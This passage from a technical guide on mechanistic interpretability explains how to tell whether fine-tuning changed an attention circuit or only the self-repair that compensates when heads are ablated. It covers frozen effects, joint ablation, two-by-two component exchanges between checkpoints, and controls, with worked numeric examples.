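When the backups are ablated too, removing head A reduces performance by almost the same amount in both checkpoints under the compensation shift, but by different amounts under the mechanism change. A remaining difference is harder to interpret in practice, because normalisation and any backups missing from the union can still compensate.

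The table uses growth in the margin because the growth scores from step 2 aren't comparable across checkpoints. They weight each logit change by the checkpoint's own probabilities, so a confident model gets smaller scores. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and an ablation changes the margin by 0.5. Weighted this way, the size of the change is 0.026 if the clean margin is 2, but only 0.00008 if it is 8, about 300 times smaller. The scores can still be used to rank heads within one checkpoint.

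The two rankings will differ somewhat even if fine-tuning changed nothing. Gong and colleagues compared the top eight heads in GPT-2 small across different samples of prompts and found that, on average, 85% of the heads on at least one of two lists were on both. If a base list and a fine-tuned list of eight have five heads in common, the figure is 5/11, or 45%. Judging whether 45% is unusually low requires the same figure for different prompt samples within each checkpoint.

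Candidate backups should come from layers after the earliest primary head, since earlier components can't respond to its removal. They should include late MLP layers, which did most of the compensating near the end of the Chinchilla model. Fine-tuning may also have moved the task to different primary heads. The chosen set would then contain unrelated heads, making the ranking of backups less reliable. Checking direct effects first would reveal this, and one can then repeat the analysis with each checkpoint's own primary heads.

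### Cost, set size and random controls

Ranking heads takes little compute. The time grows in proportion to the number of candidates, and Gong and colleagues scored all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B on 48 prompts in six minutes on one GPU, so two checkpoints would take about twelve. In GPT-2 small, 16 prompts gave almost the same recovery as 96. Neurons are far more numerous than heads, but one can estimate both ablation effects with gradients instead of ablating each neuron. A simple version needs only one forward and one backward pass with the primary set present and one of each with it removed, and it reached an ROC-AUC of 0.911.

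There is no principled way to choose *k*. Gong and colleagues used eight heads in GPT-2 small, to match the documented list, and ten in the other models. A small set leaves backups in place, while a large one removes heads with other functions. Reporting the result for several sizes, such as 4, 8, 16 and 32, shows whether the difference between checkpoints depends on *k*.

Ablating one set of heads can lower accuracy more than ablating another because it does more general damage, not because the set contains more backups. Removing the name movers and the eight documented backups left GPT-2 small's accuracy at 71%. Replacing the documented backups in that ablation with the eight heads that had the most growth gave 78%, while using the next eight heads in the ranking gave 55%. Removing the next eight also changed the model's predictions on unrelated text about six times as much as removing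 the top eight did. Measuring the effect on unrelated text in both checkpoints helps to detect this general damage.

A larger ablation can also lower the margin less than a smaller one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, whereas ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Removing the other 118 heads lowered the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already gone, because those heads were then pushing the model towards the wrong name. After a joint ablation that destroys the task, the margin may therefore be weak evidence about the backups.

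Ablating random sets of heads shows how much growth would occur after removing any group of that size. The random sets should have the same number of heads in each layer as the union and, if possible, similar ordinary ablation effects. Under the compensation shift in the table, the union's growth differs between the checkpoints by 0.8. If the growth for random sets averages 0.1 in the base checkpoint and 0.5 in the fine-tuned one, half of that difference would appear with random heads too.

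A few random sets are not enough, because their effects vary so much. When Gong and colleagues compared joint removals, they averaged 20 random sets for each sample of prompts. Removing the name movers and the eight heads with the most growth gave margins that differed from those after the documented joint ablation by 0.99 on average, compared with 1.24 for the random sets. The difference is statistically reliable, but small enough that a comparison with one or two random sets could easily have missed or reversed it.

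## Exchanging components between the two checkpoints

A joint ablation removes the same heads from both checkpoints but leaves every other difference between them intact. An exchange changes one part at a time, for example by running the base checkpoint with a head's output from the fine-tuned checkpoint. This works because both checkpoints have the same architecture and started from the same weights, so a vector from one usually means much the same in the other.

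### The two-by-two design

The design independently varies which checkpoint supplies the primary head's output and which supplies the layers after it. The researcher runs both checkpoints on the same prompt, stores the head's output vector from each, and then reruns each checkpoint with the other's vector in place of its own. *Weight Patching* (2026) calls this cross-model activation patching under a fixed input, as opposed to the usual patching between two prompts in one model. The researcher runs each of the four combinations with and without the ablation.

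In the invented example below, the head's direct effect is 2.0 in the base checkpoint and 4.0 in the fine-tuned one. Later layers restore 40% of a lost direct effect in the base checkpoint and 70% in the fine-tuned one. The ablation replaces the head's output with zeros.

| Head output from | Later layers from | Margin without ablation | Margin with ablation | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
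| Base | Base | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | 5.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 5.6 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 6.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 |

The first and last rows are the unmodified checkpoints. The ablation costs 1.2 in both, so an ordinary comparison would find no difference. The two hybrids in the middle rows reveal two changes that cancel:

- Change in the head, with base layers after it: 2.4 − 1.2 = +1.2.
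- Change in the later layers, with the base head before them: 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6.
- Interaction: 1.2 − 2.4 − 0.6 + 1.2 = −0.6.

The three numbers add up to the total difference, which is zero. The interaction is negative because changing the head adds 1.2 to the ablation effect with the base layers but only 0.6 with the fine-tuned ones.

If later layers restore a fixed share of whatever is missing, changing both the head and the share always produces an interaction in logits, so an interaction like this doesn't mean that the fine-tuned layers treat the fine-tuned head specially. Ratios are more informative here. The fine-tuned head doubles the ablation effect under either set of layers, as it should if each set restores a fixed share. If the last row had shown a fall of 0.3, the fine-tuned head would have doubled the effect under base layers and halved it under fine-tuned ones, which would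 suggest that the fine-tuned layers respond to something specific in the fine-tuned head's output.

Zero ablation removes the head's output, so it makes no difference which checkpoint the output came from, and the ablated margins must match within each set of later layers. Checking that they match tests the code without extra runs. Because they match, the runs without ablation are enough to measure the change in the head (5.4 − 4.2 = 1.2). Measuring the change in the later layers also requires the ablated runs, because the margin differs between checkpoints for many reasons unrelated to this head. With mean ablation, the researcher must choose which checkpoint's average to insert.

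### An exchange can itself cause compensation

Later layers respond to an imported output as they do to an ablation. In the example, the fine-tuned head's direct effect is 2.0 larger than the base head's, but importing the fine-tuned head's output raises the base checkpoint's margin by only 1.2. The base checkpoint's later layers offset the other 0.8, for instance because backup heads contribute less when the primary head contributes more. With the fine-tuned checkpoint's later layers, the same change in direct effect moves the margin by 0.6.

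An exchange without ablation therefore understates how much the head has changed. Repeating the exchange with all later components frozen at their outputs from the recipient's ordinary run gives the full 2.0. The difference between the frozen and unfrozen results is the compensation that the exchange caused.

### Why the earlier layers matter too

In the simple version of the design, each checkpoint's later layers receive input from its own earlier layers, so a difference in how the two sets of later layers behave could come from their inputs. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, separated the effect of the later layers from that of their inputs by pairing each checkpoint's early layers with the late layers of both checkpoints.

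For each prompt, Zhou let both models continue the text until they first disagreed about the next token. The score at that point was the logit of the fine-tuned model's token minus the logit of the base model's token. Zhou then replaced the base model's late layers with the fine-tuned model's and measured how much the score rose, once with the base model's early layers and once with the fine-tuned model's early layers.

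| Models | Rise after base early layers | Rise after fine-tuned early layers | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, on mathematics prompts | 3.43 | 3.28 | −0.15 |
| Average of five instruction-tuned models | 0.76 | 2.44 | 1.68 |

The late layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, added more than three logits even when the early layers came from a model without that training. In the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, the late layers lost about two thirds of their effect when they received the base model's state, and the interaction was positive in all five.

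Exchanging the late layers only within the fine-tuned models would produce a large effect in both rows, which might suggest that the late layers produce the new behavior by themselves. This is roughly right for OpenMath2 on mathematics but wrong for the instruction-tuned models. Exchanging them only after the base model's early layers would lead to underestimating the instruction-tuned late layers, because most of their effect would be missing.

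The pattern also varies among models fine-tuned from the same base. On 1,400 shared prompts, Zhou compared seven fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found interactions from −0.54 for OpenMath2 to 2.20 for the final Tulu 3 model. These models differ in their data and training methods, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment. Zhou fine-tuned pairs of models to give identical answers in four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. The prompts specified the format with an ordinary instruction for one model in each pair and with a made-up code for the other. The interaction was larger with the codes in all six pairs, by 5.56 logits on average for Qwen3-4B and 4.18 for Llama-3.1-8B. Late layers can therefore depend on earlier ones to different degrees even when the trained answers are the same.

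Zhou did not ablate any heads, so none of these numbers measures self-repair. But compensation probably also depends on the state the late layers receive from the early ones. A copy-suppressing head, for example, responds to the prediction already in the residual stream, and fine-tuning the early layers can strengthen that prediction. The base checkpoint's late layers might then compensate differently when they follow the fine-tuned early layers, even though their own weights are the same.

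The early layers are therefore worth adding to the design as a third choice, which gives 16 conditions, 12 of them distinct with zero ablation. The researcher replaces the whole residual stream at the chosen layer, at every token position, and lets the later layers compute their own keys and values from it. Zhou also used the fine-tuned model's final normalisation and unembedding in all four combinations, so that the output scale could not produce a difference. Using the base model's versions instead changed the average interaction only from 1.68 to 1.70.

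### Attention patterns, outputs and weights

Chhabra and colleagues took each head's attention pattern from a GPT-2 small model fine-tuned on Mary-and-John sentences and inserted it into the original model. They report that the heads of the original circuit performed their functions better with these patterns, which supports their conclusion that fine-tuning strengthened the existing mechanism.

This is evidence that the heads changed, but it doesn't show whether the later layers did, because every run used the original model's later layers and none made the exchange in the other direction. The experiment also had no runs with the head ablated, so it can't show how much of the head's contribution either model would restore. The measured improvements are what remained after the original model's later layers responded, so the heads may have changed more than these improvements suggest.

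Chhabra and colleagues also patched complete head outputs, but only from models trained on altered sentences. In the model trained to answer "John", head 8.11 had begun to copy the repeated name. Patching its attention pattern into the original model lowered performance on the original task, while patching in its output raised it. They explain this difference by distinguishing where the head attends from what it copies. But the output already includes the effect of the new attention pattern, so these two patches can't isolate the effect of what the head copies. Isolating it would take a third run, with the fine-tuned model's values and output matrix under the original attention pattern.

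Gupta and colleagues exchanged components in both directions between two late checkpoints, one from before the final reinforcement learning and one from after it. The later checkpoint was more easily swayed when a user suggested a wrong answer. Exchanging the attention patterns of six middle layers moved each checkpoint 72 to 73% of the way to the other in Tulu-3-8B, and 61 to 62% in OLMo-2-7B. Importing values while keeping the recipient's own attention patterns moved Tulu by 33 to 38% and OLMo by 21 to 28%. These percentages need not add up to 100, because the parts of a head interact.

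Copying a head's weights is a different experiment from copying its output. Copied weights process whatever the recipient's earlier layers provide, while a copied output also carries over the effects of the donor's earlier layers. Gupta and colleagues copied the query and output weights of six important heads from a base model into a fine-tuned version of it. The rate at which the fine-tuned model gave in to wrong suggestions was 0.80 before the copying and 0.81 to 0.82 after. Those weights therefore don't explain the difference between the models, but the heads' outputs may still differ because their inputs do.

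The location of the exchange within the head also matters. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches each head's result before the output matrix, which is convenient within one model. Between checkpoints, the recipient's output matrix would transform the donor's result into a vector that neither checkpoint would produce on its own. Importing the donor's vector after the donor's output matrix avoids this.

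### When an exchange seems to work in only one direction

An exploratory experiment from 2026 used a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. Copying the outputs of 17 attention heads from the original model into this model raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 27 out of 36, close to the original model's 30. The experimenter described the effect as one-way because the harmful behaviour could not be transferred to the original model.

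The reverse test added a single direction, computed from the average difference between the two models, to the original model's residual stream instead of copying the same 17 heads. Safe answers fell from 14 to 9 out of 15, while a random direction of the same size lowered them to 12. The two tests used different interventions, so their results don't establish that copying heads works only one way.

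If copying the same heads did fail in reverse, compensation would be one possible reason. The original model's later layers might offset the harmful outputs more than the fine-tuned model's later layers offset the safe ones. Several other explanations would also fit:

- The search picked these heads because they restored safe answers in the harmful model. Other heads might be better at transferring the harm.
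- The fine-tuning had changed MLP weights, and the harmful behaviour may need those changes as well as the heads' outputs.
- The original model may prefer safe answers by a wide margin, so that an equally large shift doesn't change what it writes.

*The Convergence Gap* (2026) exchanged the same parts in both directions and still found an asymmetry. It measured the distance between the predictions read from intermediate layers and the model's final prediction. Putting the base model's late MLP layers into instruction-tuned models reduced this distance by 0.63 in the last fifth of the network. Putting the instruction-tuned late MLP layers into base models increased it by only 0.07, which was not clearly different from zero. This asymmetry could arise without compensation if the instruction-tuned late layers need the earlier state they were trained with, as Zhou's results suggest.

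The choice of outcome measure can also make an exchange look more complete than it is. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) copied the internal states for one word from three trained models into the untrained original. The original's correct answers rose from 41 to 47, 47 and 49 out of 56, close to the trained models' own 47, 46 and 51, but the exchange transferred only 38%, 39% and 21% of the gain in the margin. Measuring an asymmetry on the margin, first with the later components free and then with them frozen, would show whether compensation contributes to it.

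### Checks on imported activations

A checkpoint that receives its own activations should behave exactly as before. Zhou's exchanges passed this test with an exact match, and Gupta and colleagues reproduced the original logits to four decimal places. A failure usually means that the code patches the wrong position or layer, or rounds the stored values. The test doesn't show whether the other checkpoint's activations are compatible with the recipient.

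Matched random heads are a useful control here, as in a joint ablation, but the researcher has to check that they are unrelated to the behaviour. In Gupta and colleagues' first set of controls, two random groups of layers in Tulu moved 63 to 74% of the difference, about as much as the chosen layers. Both groups included layer 17, which holds an important head of the same circuit. Gupta and colleagues then excluded such layers and drew 20 new random groups for each model, and none moved as much as 30%. But they discovered the role of layer 17 from the same questions, so that part of the result needs testing on new questions.

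In *The Convergence Gap*, replacing MLP layers before the late ones also reduced the distance in the instruction-tuned models, by 0.38, so the paper doesn't claim that only the late layers have this effect.

It is harder to test whether the later layers can use the imported activations. Fine-tuning might rotate the directions in which a model stores information, and the recipient would then process intact activations incorrectly. Zhou tested for this by fitting the rotation that best aligned the two models' activations on half of the prompts and applying it to the other half. The average interaction barely changed, from 1.609 to 1.615, so a single overall rotation can't explain the results.

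In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained linear classifiers on one checkpoint's activations to recognise AI-written text and applied them to the other checkpoint. The classifiers lost little accuracy at the positions of the text itself, but much more in the upper third of the network at the last position, where the model forms its answer. Name movers and other late heads write there, so their outputs may be among the riskiest to exchange.

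A classifier can read information that the later layers don't use, so a test of behaviour is more convincing. One can import the donor head's output once from the prompt under study and once from a matched prompt with the opposite answer. If the recipient can use the signal, the second import should move its margin towards the opposite answer. Freezing the later components in both runs keeps strong compensation from being mistaken for a failure to use the signal. The size of the shift also matters. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) treats a change in log-probability that doesn't alter the ranking of answers as a sign that a patch affects the model, but not that it transfers a computation. As a control, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* imports outputs from a prompt that follows the same rule with different words, so any remaining effect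 can't depend on the particular words.

Hybrids can also behave unlike either checkpoint. Laubrock measured how well models distinguish AI-written from human-written textbook summaries, on a scale where 0 is chance and negative scores mean the model tends to mistake each kind for the other. The base version of the model Apertus scored 0.43 and its fine-tuned version scored −0.04. A hybrid with the first 8 layers from the fine-tuned version and the other 24 from the base version scored −0.50. On a factual task that fine-tuning had hardly affected, the same kind of hybrid scored close to both checkpoints.

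As Laubrock points out, that control is inconclusive. Both versions did well on the factual task, whereas scores near chance are easier to disturb. In the two-by-two design, it therefore helps to check a hybrid's margin before ablation. If that margin is far outside the range of the two checkpoints' margins, the exchange has probably changed more than the head or layers under study, and the hybrid's ablation effect is weak evidence about either checkpoint.

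## Judging whether the mechanism or the compensation changed

Ablating head A lowers the margin by 1.5 in the base checkpoint but by only 0.6 in the fine-tuned one. The difference could come from a change in compensation, a change in the mechanism, or both. Freezing, joint ablation and exchange give different results in each case.

### The running example under every test

To complete the example, suppose that a single backup, head B, does all the repair. Head B adds 0.2 to the margin before any ablation, in both checkpoints. Normalisation restores nothing, and no other component uses head A's output. All values are in logits.

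| Measurement | Base | Compensation shift | Mechanism change | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect of head A | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Frozen effect of head A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Head B's direct effect after removing A | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Joint ablation of A and B | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Ablation effect, fine-tuned head A with base later layers | | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.25 |
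| Ablation effect, base head A with fine-tuned later layers | | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The frozen effect measures what head A contributes when head B can't respond. It stays at 2.0 under a compensation shift, falls to 0.8 under a mechanism change and rises to 3.0 when both have changed. Subtracting the ablation effect from the frozen effect gives the amount restored, which is 0.5 in the base checkpoint and 1.4, 0.2 and 2.4 in the three fine-tuned ones, in the same order.

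Head B does all the repair, so its increase from its usual 0.2 gives the same amounts. Dividing that increase by the frozen effect gives the restored share, which is 25% for the base checkpoint and 70%, 25% and 80% for the others. Head B is therefore no weaker as a backup under the mechanism change, although it reaches only 0.4.

Joint ablation removes everything the two heads contribute. Subtracting the 0.2 lost by ablating head B alone leaves 2.0, 2.0, 0.8 and 3.0, which matches the frozen effects. Without this subtraction, a change in head B's ordinary contribution could look like a change in head A.

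The exchange shows whether the head or the later layers account for the smaller ablation effect. If only the compensation changed, the fine-tuned head has the base checkpoint's effect of 1.5 with the base later layers, and the base head has an effect of 0.6 with the fine-tuned later layers. If only the mechanism changed, the two values are swapped. If both changed, the fine-tuned head could raise the effect by half, to 2.25, while the fine-tuned later layers cut the base head's effect to 0.4. Together, these changes give 1.5 × (2.25/1.5) × (0.4/1.5) = 0.6.

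In this idealised example, the frozen effect and the ordinary ablation effect would be enough to tell whether the mechanism or the compensation changed. The other tests are useful because they can fail for different reasons. For example, joint ablation can fail if the list of backups is incomplete, and an exchange can fail if one checkpoint can't use the other's activations.

With real data, one also has to decide how small a difference counts as no change, preferably before measuring it. Suppose the limit is 0.2 logits. If the 95% interval for the change in frozen effect runs from −0.15 to 0.05, the change in head A's contribution is within the limit. An interval from −0.6 to 0.5 also includes zero, but head A could have lost 30% of its direct effect. A statistically nonsignificant difference is therefore not enough to establish a compensation shift.

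### When the tests disagree

Head A writes the same vector in all the checkpoints below. Each fine-tuned checkpoint has one complication that makes some of the tests give conflicting results.

| Measurement | Base | Missed backup | New use of head A | Weaker dose | Doubled logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A's direct effect, no ablation | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Frozen effect | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
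| Ablation effect | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Head B before and after removing A | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.4, 1.4 |
| Joint ablation of A and B | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 4.4 |

If head B restores 0.7 and an unlisted backup, head C, restores another 0.7, ablating heads A and B together lowers the margin by only 1.5. That suggests head A contributes less than before, even though the frozen effect is unchanged. The frozen effect is the better guide here because measuring it doesn't require a list of backups. Heads A and B normally contribute 2.2 together, so the 0.7 shortfall is an estimate of how much unlisted components and normalisation restored. Ranking the remaining heads again with both A and B removed may reveal head C.

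A joint effect larger than the sum of the ordinary contributions suggests a new use of head A, meaning that other components have begun to rely on its output and contribute 0.4 less without it. The connection from head A to these later components has changed in the unablated model, and path patching between them can locate the change. Head A itself hasn't changed and head B compensates as before, so this is neither a mechanism change in head A nor a compensation shift. A missed backup and a new use can cancel each other, so a joint effect of exactly 2.2 doesn't rule out either.

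Under the weaker dose, the replacement still carries 0.4 of head A's direct effect, perhaps because the head's average output in this checkpoint favours the correct answer. The frozen effect is therefore smaller than the direct effect in the ordinary run. Head B restores 0.4 of the 1.6 removed, which is the same quarter as usual. Repeating the ablation at a matched dose should remove the difference between the checkpoints.

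The frozen effect and the exchange disagree more confusingly if fine-tuning doubles the unembedding, and therefore the logits. The frozen effect rises to 4.0, as if head A had become stronger. In the exchange, the fine-tuned head still has an effect of 1.5 with the base model's later layers, but the base head has an effect of 3.0 with the fine-tuned model's later layers, as if those layers compensated less. Neither change happened, since the later layers still restore 25% of the effect. Zhou avoids this problem by using one checkpoint's final normalisation and unembedding in every combination.

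If only the exchange disagrees with the other tests, the disagreement may be an artifact of the hybrid. Laubrock copied internal states from the fine-tuned version of Apertus into the base version, at the positions after the text that the model had to judge. At layer 12, this lowered the base version's score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned version scored −0.04. Copying states the other way at layers 14 to 20 fully restored the fine-tuned version's performance. An exchange result that depends this much on layer and direction deserves less weight than a frozen effect measured within each checkpoint.

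*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a control that separates the effect of the imported information from the disturbance caused by importing it. The paper imported states between two checkpoints on pairs of arithmetic problems that differed in the digit carried from one column to the next. It took the margin after importing states from the problem with the opposite carry, then subtracted the margin after importing states from the same problem. This cancels any disturbance common to both imports. The experiment was exploratory and used only 15 problem pairs, but the control is simple to add.

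The ablation effects in the running example already have some of this protection, because each is a difference between two runs of the same hybrid. A disturbance that lowers the margin equally in both runs cancels out, but one that changes how head B responds would still distort the result.

### Whether compensation belongs to the circuit

Suppose all the tests agree on a compensation shift. It is still debatable whether fine-tuning has changed the circuit.

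Wang and colleagues proposed a *completeness* criterion, which implies that a change in the compensation is also a change in the mechanism. A circuit should match the full model's margin when both are intact, and still match it after any subset of the circuit's heads is removed from both. They give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one. Either circuit alone reproduces the behaviour, but an explanation that includes only one of them is incomplete, because the full model can still use the other when that one is removed.

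They also built a simplified circuit for the Mary-and-John task without the backup or negative name movers. Its margin was within 0.1 of the full model's, while their 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. But removing random sets of heads showed that the simplified circuit was incomplete, so matching the model's ordinary performance can't show whether the backups belong in the circuit. Completeness is a demanding standard, though. A search for the worst removals found some that made even the 26-head circuit differ from the model by 3.09, or 87% of the original margin.

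The parallel circuits example doesn't fully answer the question for backups, because both of those circuits run all the time. A head that contributes only after an ablation doesn't help produce the unablated model's answer. Gong and colleagues conclude that no single circuit found in the unablated model can explain a model that repairs itself, and that an explanation should also describe which components take over after a failure.

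Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, then found that part of it was a side effect of normalisation. They suggest that many other cases may be uninteresting consequences of ablation, which can create internal states that no input would produce. If so, a compensation shift may only mean that the two checkpoints react differently to an artificial disturbance. They don't claim this about all self-repair, since normalisation explains only part of it, and they think its presence in many models reveals something about how models work.

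If a component has a large direct effect but removing it changes nothing, it is unclear what its true effect is. Philosophers have a similar problem with the counterfactual theory of causation, under which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability research has inherited this theory's weaknesses, including its tendency to miss causes when several are each sufficient for the same effect.

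Another weakness is that dependence isn't always transitive. In an example that Mueller borrows from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, head B's growth depends on the removal of head A, and the margin depends on head B's growth, but the margin may be the same with or without head A.

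According to Mueller, someone who wants to edit or prune a model may need only the components that affect the output directly, but predicting how the model will behave on new inputs also requires some of the internal dependencies that leave the output unchanged. One can study these dependencies by using an internal component's activation as the outcome. Mueller did this for a feature in Pythia-70M that predicts the next item in a list, and found earlier features that feed it but were missing from a circuit traced from the final logits. For a checkpoint comparison, the equivalent is to measure head B's response as well as the margin.

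If the heads were always coupled, compensation would be part of ordinary computation. The evidence from Ahmad and colleagues favours this for the neurons they studied, which responded to changes in the primary neurons within the range found on real prompts. The responses also didn't depend on one kind of intervention. Of 31 directions, 15 began to support the correct verdict on both true and false statements under all three interventions tested: swapping activations, a learned perturbation of the weights' singular values, and both together. The learned perturbation is unnatural, so the responses to changes within the normal range are better evidence that compensation isn't just a by-product of the intervention.

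The consequences for the running example are easier to see if we assume that head B's contribution changes linearly with head A's direct effect. That direct effect is 2.0 on a typical prompt and higher or lower on others.

| Head A's direct effect | Head B, base | Head B, compensation shift | A + B, base | A + B, compensation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ablated) | 0.70 | 1.60 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
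| 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.45 | 1.90 |
| 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 3.0 | −0.05 | −0.50 | 2.95 | 2.50 |

When head A's direct effect is 2.0, the two checkpoints behave identically unless head A is ablated. But across prompts where that effect ranges from 1.0 to 3.0, the two heads' combined contribution varies by 1.5 in the base checkpoint and by only 0.6 in the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning has made the answer less sensitive to head A on ordinary prompts, so the compensation shift is also a change in normal operation. Plotting head B's contribution against head A's across unablated prompts can suggest that head B responds to head A, but the prompt may drive both heads, so small changes in dose are a better test.

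If a mechanism change lowers head A's direct effect to 0.8 while the coupling stays fixed, head B keeps the base checkpoint's line and contributes 0.5 in the ordinary run instead of 0.2. Joint ablation then lowers the margin by 1.3, not the 1.0 in the earlier table, which assumed that head B's ordinary contribution stayed the same. The ablation, frozen and exchange effects are unaffected. A backup's ordinary contribution may therefore increase because the primary head is weaker, even if the backup's own weights haven't changed.

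Whether the mechanism changed depends on the claim being tested. After a compensation shift, head A contributes as much as before, but removing it does a different amount of damage. The model still reaches its ordinary answers in the same way if head B responds only to damage, but not if the coupling is always active. Someone who plans to suppress sycophancy in a deployed model by ablating heads needs to know what removing them does, and should count the backups as part of what they have to remove. For an account of how fine-tuning changed ordinary answers, it is better to include a backup only if it contributes, or responds to head A, in the normal range.

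### Controls for the whole study

Even perfect measurements of two checkpoints describe only one training run. In Zhou's comparison of ordinary instructions with made-up codes, the codes always made the late layers depend more on the early ones, but by very different amounts from one training seed to the next:

| Base model | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.05 | 9.50 | 4.13 | 5.56 |
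| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.09 | 3.72 | 6.73 | 4.18 |

These differences don't measure self-repair, but there is no reason to expect compensation to vary less. A study that used only seed 2 of Qwen3-4B would have reported an effect three times as large as one that used only seed 1. The direction of the effect is better established than its size, because all six differences are positive, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if both signs were equally likely.

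Three seeds also give a poor estimate of the uncertainty. Zhou's 95% interval for Qwen3-4B runs from 3.07 to 9.47, almost exactly the range of the three results, because the bootstrap can only resample the existing runs. It draws the lowest run three times in 1 of 27 samples (3.7%), more often than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end. A *t*-interval for the same three results would run from −3.0 to 14.1. It makes sense to publish every seed's result alongside the average.

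A checkpoint fine-tuned on unrelated data shows how much difference any further training would make. Zhou trained Llama-3.1-8B on code and on biomedical text, which reduced its loss on new text of the same kind by 4.66% and 4.81%. On the shared prompts, the late layers' dependence on the early ones hardly changed (−0.002 and +0.018 logits), but on biomedical prompts the biomedical model's dependence rose to 0.283. The control's training data therefore has to be unrelated to the prompts in the comparison, and the control has to have learned something from it. The control should also have had about as much training as the checkpoint it is compared with. Zhou's two models were trained much less than a typical instruction-tuned model, so they can't rule out an effect of the amount of training.

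One can also test the procedure on a change whose cause is known. Multiplying head A's output by 0.4 in a copy of the base checkpoint changes the mechanism without changing any later weights. The frozen effect should fall from 2.0 to 0.8, while the restored share should stay at 25%. A compensation change is harder to create, but one could try training only the later layers, with head A ablated on some prompts, while penalising any change in the unablated logits. The procedure should be able to distinguish these two models before it is used on a checkpoint where the cause of the change is unknown.

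Reversible training is a more realistic but less precise test. Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Mary-and-John sentences that ended in a random name, and the name movers lost their ability to copy the correct name. Retraining on the original sentences restored the ability and made it stronger than in the base model. A good procedure should detect the loss and recovery of head 9.9's contribution. It doesn't have to find the same compensation in the base and retrained models, since nobody planted or measured the compensation.

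Researchers should fix the outcome measure before they know the results and disclose any later change. Zhou had to change the original margin, which used the base model's top-ranked wrong token as the competitor, because the two kinds of prompt led to the same competitor in only 2 of 468 cases. Zhou switched to a common competitor and also reported the target's logit alone, which gave smaller increases of 2.15 for Qwen3-4B and 4.13 for Llama-3.1-8B.

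### Reading a published claim

A reader can check most claims about a changed circuit with these questions:

1. Is the claim about a component's ordinary role or about what happens when someone removes it?
2. Did both checkpoints receive the same prompts, in a format that both could use?
3. Was the ablation equally strong in both, in dose or in change of activation?
4. Does the difference have the same direction in logits and as a share?
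5. Is there a direct or frozen effect for each checkpoint?
6. If the study removed backups, did it search for them in both checkpoints?
7. If it exchanged components, did it do so in both directions, with and without the ablation?
8. Does the result hold across several training runs, and is it absent after unrelated training?

A study that fails only the fifth question can still show that removal has a different effect after fine-tuning, but it can't show why. Chhabra and colleagues pass the fifth question when they claim that fine-tuning strengthened the original heads, because the larger direct effects they measured support that claim without the ablation.

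Rushing and Nanda defend ablation on the grounds that self-repair rarely hides which components matter most. This defence works well for a clear ranking within one checkpoint. Suppose the strongest head has a direct effect of 2.0 and the next has 0.1. Even if later components restore 70% of the strongest head's effect and none of the next head's, the ablation effects are 0.6 and 0.1. Repair of the strongest head would have to exceed 95% to reverse their order.

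The defence can fail on narrow tasks where repair is complete, and it is much weaker when the claim is about how much an ablation effect differs in size between checkpoints. If the restored share rises from 25% to 70%, the strongest head's ablation effect falls by 60%, just as it would if the head had lost 60% of its direct effect. The head still ranks first at both checkpoints, so comparing rankings doesn't reveal the change. Weaker heads can also cross the cutoff for inclusion when compensation changes more for some than for others. The two checkpoints then appear to have different circuits even though the output of every head in them is unchanged.
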